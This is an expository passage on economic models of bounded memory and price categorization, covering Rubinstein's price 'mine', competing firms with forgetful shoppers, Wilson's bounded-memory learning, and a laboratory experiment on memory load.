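The sellers in Dow's problem set their prices without regard to what the shopper can remember. Rubinstein dropped this assumption in a 1993 article that grew out of his working paper on price recognition. In his model, a monopolist knows how much a good is worth today, buyers try to infer its value from the price, and some buyers can sort prices into more categories than others.

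### A price that works as a trap

The version in Rubinstein's textbook has two buyers who each want one unit. One, here called Ann, can sort prices into three categories, and the other, Ben, into only two. Suppose the good is worth 60 to each buyer on half of all days and 20 on the other half. Production costs nothing on low-value days. On high-value days it costs 40 to serve Ann and 90 to serve Ben, so the seller wants to sell only to Ann but must offer both the same price. The seller announces in advance how prices will depend on the day and must keep to the announcement.

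If Ann and Ben could both recognise every price, the seller could earn at most 20 a day on average, by charging just under 20 on low-value days and more than either would pay on high-value days.

Three prices work better. The seller charges 59 on high-value days, and on low-value days charges 18 nine times out of ten and 40 the tenth time. Nobody should pay 40, because the seller charges it only when the good is worth 20. Ann buys at 18 and 59 and refuses 40. Ben has one cutoff, so he must put 40 in the same category as either 18 or 59. If he puts it with 59, buying in that category would gain him 1 on half of all days but lose him 20 on one day in twenty. He would therefore refuse both prices and buy only at 18, gaining 0.9 a day on average. If he puts 40 with 18, the best he can do is buy only at 59, gaining 0.5 a day. He therefore chooses the lower cutoff, between 18 and 40, and doesn't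 buy on high-value days, as the seller wanted. The seller earns 25.7 a day, and could get close to 30 by offering smaller discounts and charging 40 less often.

Rubinstein calls the middle price a "mine". The mine works only because he requires every category to be an unbroken range of prices. Dow's problem doesn't need this rule, because the shopper would never want any other kind of category, but Ben would gain from breaking it. If he could label 18 and 59 "extreme" and put 40 in a separate category, two categories would serve him as well as three serve Ann, even though the label "extreme" was useless to Dow's shopper.

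A second version of the model gives a reason why a buyer might be unable to do this. Each price has two parts, such as a list price and a fee. Both parts are large on high-value days. On low-value days both are usually small, but occasionally one is large and the other small. Ben can score each part and add the scores, but he cannot consider the two parts together. The two matching offers (both parts large or both small) have the same combined score as the two mismatched ones, so no threshold can separate the two kinds. Ann can check whether the parts match. These two-part prices are closer to the complicated offers that made forgetting a price plausible, though Ben's difficulty here is with calculation and he need not forget anything.

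### Two sellers who compete

Chen and colleagues put shoppers with Dow's kind of memory into a market with two competing firms. Production is free, and nobody will pay more than 1. Some consumers are captive, meaning they consider only one firm, while the others compare prices. If the second firm's price exactly equals the average a shopper remembers, the shopper buys there.

Suppose each firm has 10% of all consumers captive and the remaining 80% compare prices. The paper's formulas then give the following results when the shoppers who compare prices use the best cutoffs.

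| Memory of comparing shoppers | Prices that firms charge | Comparing shoppers pay | Captive consumers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No categories | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Two categories | 1/6 (75% of the time) or 1/2 (25%) | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| Three categories | 0.15 (58%), 0.31 (28%) or 0.65 (14%) | 0.184 | 0.263 |
| Perfect | anything from 1/9 to 1 | 0.181 | 0.275 |

Firms charge only one price in each category. For example, the shoppers with no categories remember every first price as 0.2. A firm that cuts its price below 0.2 wins no extra customers, because shoppers who see the lower price first will not remember it. A firm that raises its price keeps only its captives, and even at a price of 1 it earns no more from them than the 0.1 it already earned. With two categories, separated by a cutoff of 1/3, shoppers notice when a price moves from "high" to "low", so firms have a reason to offer the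 lower price.

Each firm earns 0.1 in every row of the table. Whatever the comparing shoppers save as their memory improves, the captive consumers pay.

The first cutoff brings shoppers who compare prices about two thirds of the way from no memory to perfect memory. Chen and colleagues take this rapid improvement as a sign that markets adjust to poor memory. But Dow's shopper got 75% of the way with one bit of memory when the price distribution was fixed and uniform, so competition is not needed to explain the improvement.

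Competition changes the best categories. They had equal widths when prices came from a fixed uniform distribution. With competing sellers, the best three categories run from 0.11 to 0.23, from 0.23 to 0.48 and from 0.48 to 1. *Limited Memory, Categorization, and Competition* (Chen, Iyer and Pazgal, 2010), the published version of the paper, concludes that shoppers have a reason to devote more memory to low prices, because doing so leads firms to charge less.

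This can only be a motive for shoppers as a group. When firms charge 1/6 or 1/2 and the average price is 0.25, a single shopper who remembered only that average would still always get the lower price, because she would buy at the second firm if it charged 1/6 and go back to the first if it charged 1/2. Her own categories save her no money, and she is too small a part of the market to affect prices, so she would leave remembering to the others if it took any effort.

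Firms do profit when memories differ. Suppose half of the comparing shoppers have perfect memory and the other half have no categories. Solving the paper's equilibrium condition for this case gives each firm a profit of about 0.132, a third more than when all comparing shoppers are alike. Firms mostly charge between 0.18 and 0.33 to attract the shoppers who remember exactly, but 16% of the time they charge more than 0.67. Even a firm charging 1 sells to some shoppers who are not captive. They saw its price first, remember it as the average price, 0.33, find a high price at the second firm and go back. Rubinstein's monopolist also gained from the difference between Ann and Ben, since the trap would not have worked on identical buyers.

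### Rewriting memory after every signal

Dow's shopper stores one impression and uses it once, whereas the agent in Wilson's *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (2003) has to keep updating a small memory as evidence arrives. The world is in one of two equally likely conditions, H or L, and the condition never changes. In each period the agent gets a signal, h or l, that is correct with a fixed probability, say 60%. After each signal there is a small chance that the agent must guess the condition, earning 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one.

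The agent has a fixed number of memory states and no other record of the past, not even of how much time has passed. The states are numbered from 1, where the agent is most convinced of L, up to the highest, where it is most convinced of H. Wilson shows that if the agent expects a long run of signals, the best rule is to move up one state after h and down one after l, except in the two extreme states, which the agent should leave only with a small probability after a contrary signal.

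An example with three memory states shows why. An agent who never left an extreme state would act on the first signal and be right 60% of the time. One who left after every contrary signal would be right 63% of the time in the long run, and one who left very rarely would be right 69% of the time. However rarely the agent leaves, it spends 2.25 times as long in the correct extreme state as in the wrong one, which is the square of 0.6/0.4. Leaving less often helps only by reducing the time spent in the middle state, where the agent's guess is no better than a coin toss. With five states the agent is right 84% of the time, but no finite number of states gives certainty.

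Randomising helps this agent for the same reason it helped the absent-minded driver. The agent passes through the same memory state many times without knowing how often, and counting contrary signals would take extra states. Wilson proves that the best rule is always multiselves-consistent, so the agent never gains by departing from it in a single decision. The proof relies on the chance of having to guess being the same in every period, which makes all periods look alike. In the version published under the same title, Wilson (2014) describes the best rule as an equilibrium among many players, with a different player choosing at each memory state in each period.

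Over a short stretch, this agent seems to show confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Wilson gives an example with four memory states. One person starts in state 2, leaning towards L, and another in state 3, leaning towards H. Both receive the signals l, h, h. The first drops to state 1 and probably ignores the rest, while the second drops to state 2 and then climbs to state 4, so each ends up more convinced of their original view.

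Wilson compares this with a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same studies of its deterrent effect and moved further apart. The two cases are similar, but the disagreement in Wilson's example depends on the order of the signals. If the same three signals had arrived in the order h, h, l, both people would probably have agreed, finishing in state 4.

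### When more memory is worthless

In Wilson's problem, old evidence never goes out of date. Wilson's *Supplement* (2014) to the published paper proves that, under a stated condition, each extra memory state strictly raises the agent's expected payoff. Monte and Said's *The Value of (Bounded) Memory in a Changing World* (2013) reaches a different conclusion when the world can switch between H and L. Their example is a firm that decides each period whether to make a product, when demand moves between high and low and sales are only an imperfect signal of it.

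If signals are correct 90% of the time and demand switches with a probability of at least 9% per period, the firm should follow the latest signal. Two memory states are enough for that, and even a firm with unlimited memory could do no better in the long run. The general condition is a switch probability of at least γ(1 − γ), where γ is the probability that a signal is correct.

If the chance of a switch is 8%, a third state doesn't help, even though a longer memory would. A middle state helps the firm ignore misleading signals, but it also slows the firm's reaction when demand really has changed, and the delay does more harm. A fourth state helps slightly, raising the share of correct decisions from about 83.6% to 83.7%. Monte and Said prove the result about the third state for rules that treat H and L symmetrically and never move the wrong way after a signal. When switches are very rare,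 the best three-state rule again leaves its extreme states only at random, as in Wilson's model.

In Dow's model, the first store's price is unchanged when the shopper goes back. If it could change in the meantime, remembering its category would be less useful, and finer categories would help less too.

### Memory load in the laboratory

All of these models assume that memory limits affect choices. Sanjurjo (2015), in *Search, Memory, and Choice Error*, tested this with 58 students at the University of Alicante, each of whom did 60 choice tasks. Each task had two, three or four options, and each option had as many attributes as the task had options. Each attribute was a whole number from −10 to 10, and an option was worth the sum of its attributes. The students saw the numbers one at a time, each only once but for as long as they liked, and then chose an option. At the end, the experimenter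 drew four tasks at random and paid four euros for each one in which the student had chosen the best option.

In half of the tasks the students saw all the attributes of one option before moving to the next. In the other half they saw the first attribute of every option, then the second, and so on. The information was the same, but in the second order they had to keep several running totals in mind. Sanjurjo also kept these totals close together so that students could not drop an option early.

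| Options × attributes | Correct choices, option by option | Correct choices, attribute by attribute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 94.7% | 92.9% |
| 3 × 3 | 87.6% | 77.9% |
| 4 × 4 | 76.6% | 48.7% |

The difference was statistically significant in the two larger sets of tasks, but not in the smallest. Since only the order changed, the extra mistakes must come from what the students had to remember.

The experiment supports the general idea of a memory limit, but it does not test Dow's categories, because a student who chose wrongly might have remembered a total as "fairly high", forgotten it completely or added it up incorrectly. An experimenter looking for optimal categories would have to check whether people treat all first prices on one side of a cutoff alike, and whether the cutoff moves when the second store becomes cheaper.

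In the task most like Dow's, students saw two options one at a time and had to remember one total while working out the other. They were right about 95% of the time. Dow's assumption that the shopper remembers only a category therefore looks too severe for simple offers seen a few seconds apart. The larger tasks give it more support, which fits the defence that the model is meant for complicated purchases.

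### Forgetting without allowing for it

Dow's shopper knows that she will forget and prepares for it. *A Memory Based Model of Bounded Rationality* (Mullainathan 2000, published 2002) contrasts this "optimal storage" with the behavior of a naive person, who treats whatever they recall as the whole truth. Mullainathan starts from the naive person because experiments suggest that people understand their own memory poorly and don't correct for its mistakes.

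In Mullainathan's model, a person forecasts their income. Past income is on record, but the person must rely on memory for events such as a compliment from the boss. A past event is easier to recall if it resembles what is happening now, or if the person recalled it recently. A compliment therefore reminds the person of other good news and makes them too optimistic. Because recalling those memories makes them easier to recall again, the optimism fades slowly. Even irrelevant details can change the forecast if they bring informative memories to mind.

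People can make biased forecasts without being naive. In *Optimally Imprecise Memory and Biased Forecasts* (2020), Azeredo da Silveira, Sung and Woodford study such forecasts in a model closer to Dow's, where people make the best use of a memory that holds only limited information about the past.

Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2026), in *Limited Memory, Learning, and Stochastic Choice*, also assume that people are naive, but they limit what people can recall, not what they store. They cite psychological evidence that people store much more than they can recall at once. In their basic model, every past experience is equally likely to be recalled, and the average number recalled stays the same however long the history grows. If a person recalls ten experiences on average, then in about 90% of decisions they will recall no instance of something that happens 1% of the time. Such people therefore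 give too little weight to rare events they have learned about from experience.

Their choices also never settle down completely. Someone deciding whether to go to the gym may remember good visits one week and bad ones the next, and choose differently although nothing else has changed. Dow's shopper, by contrast, always makes the same choice when she sees the same two prices, so she repeats any mistake. An experiment could tell the two kinds of forgetting apart by showing people the same pair of prices several times, mixed in with other pairs.

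Dow's shopper can be naive about her memory and still choose well. Suppose both prices are uniform between 0 and 1, and she remembers only whether the first was "low" (below 0.5) or "high". At the second store, she may wrongly believe that a low first price was exactly 0.25, when 0.25 is only the category's average. She still buys there whenever the second price is below 0.25, which is the best rule anyway. She does need the correct average, which she learns from long experience, and random recall of past prices could mislead her about it. But if she estimated each category's average from just four recalled prices, she would pay about 0.0026 more per trip on average, one twelfth of what the bit of memory saves her.
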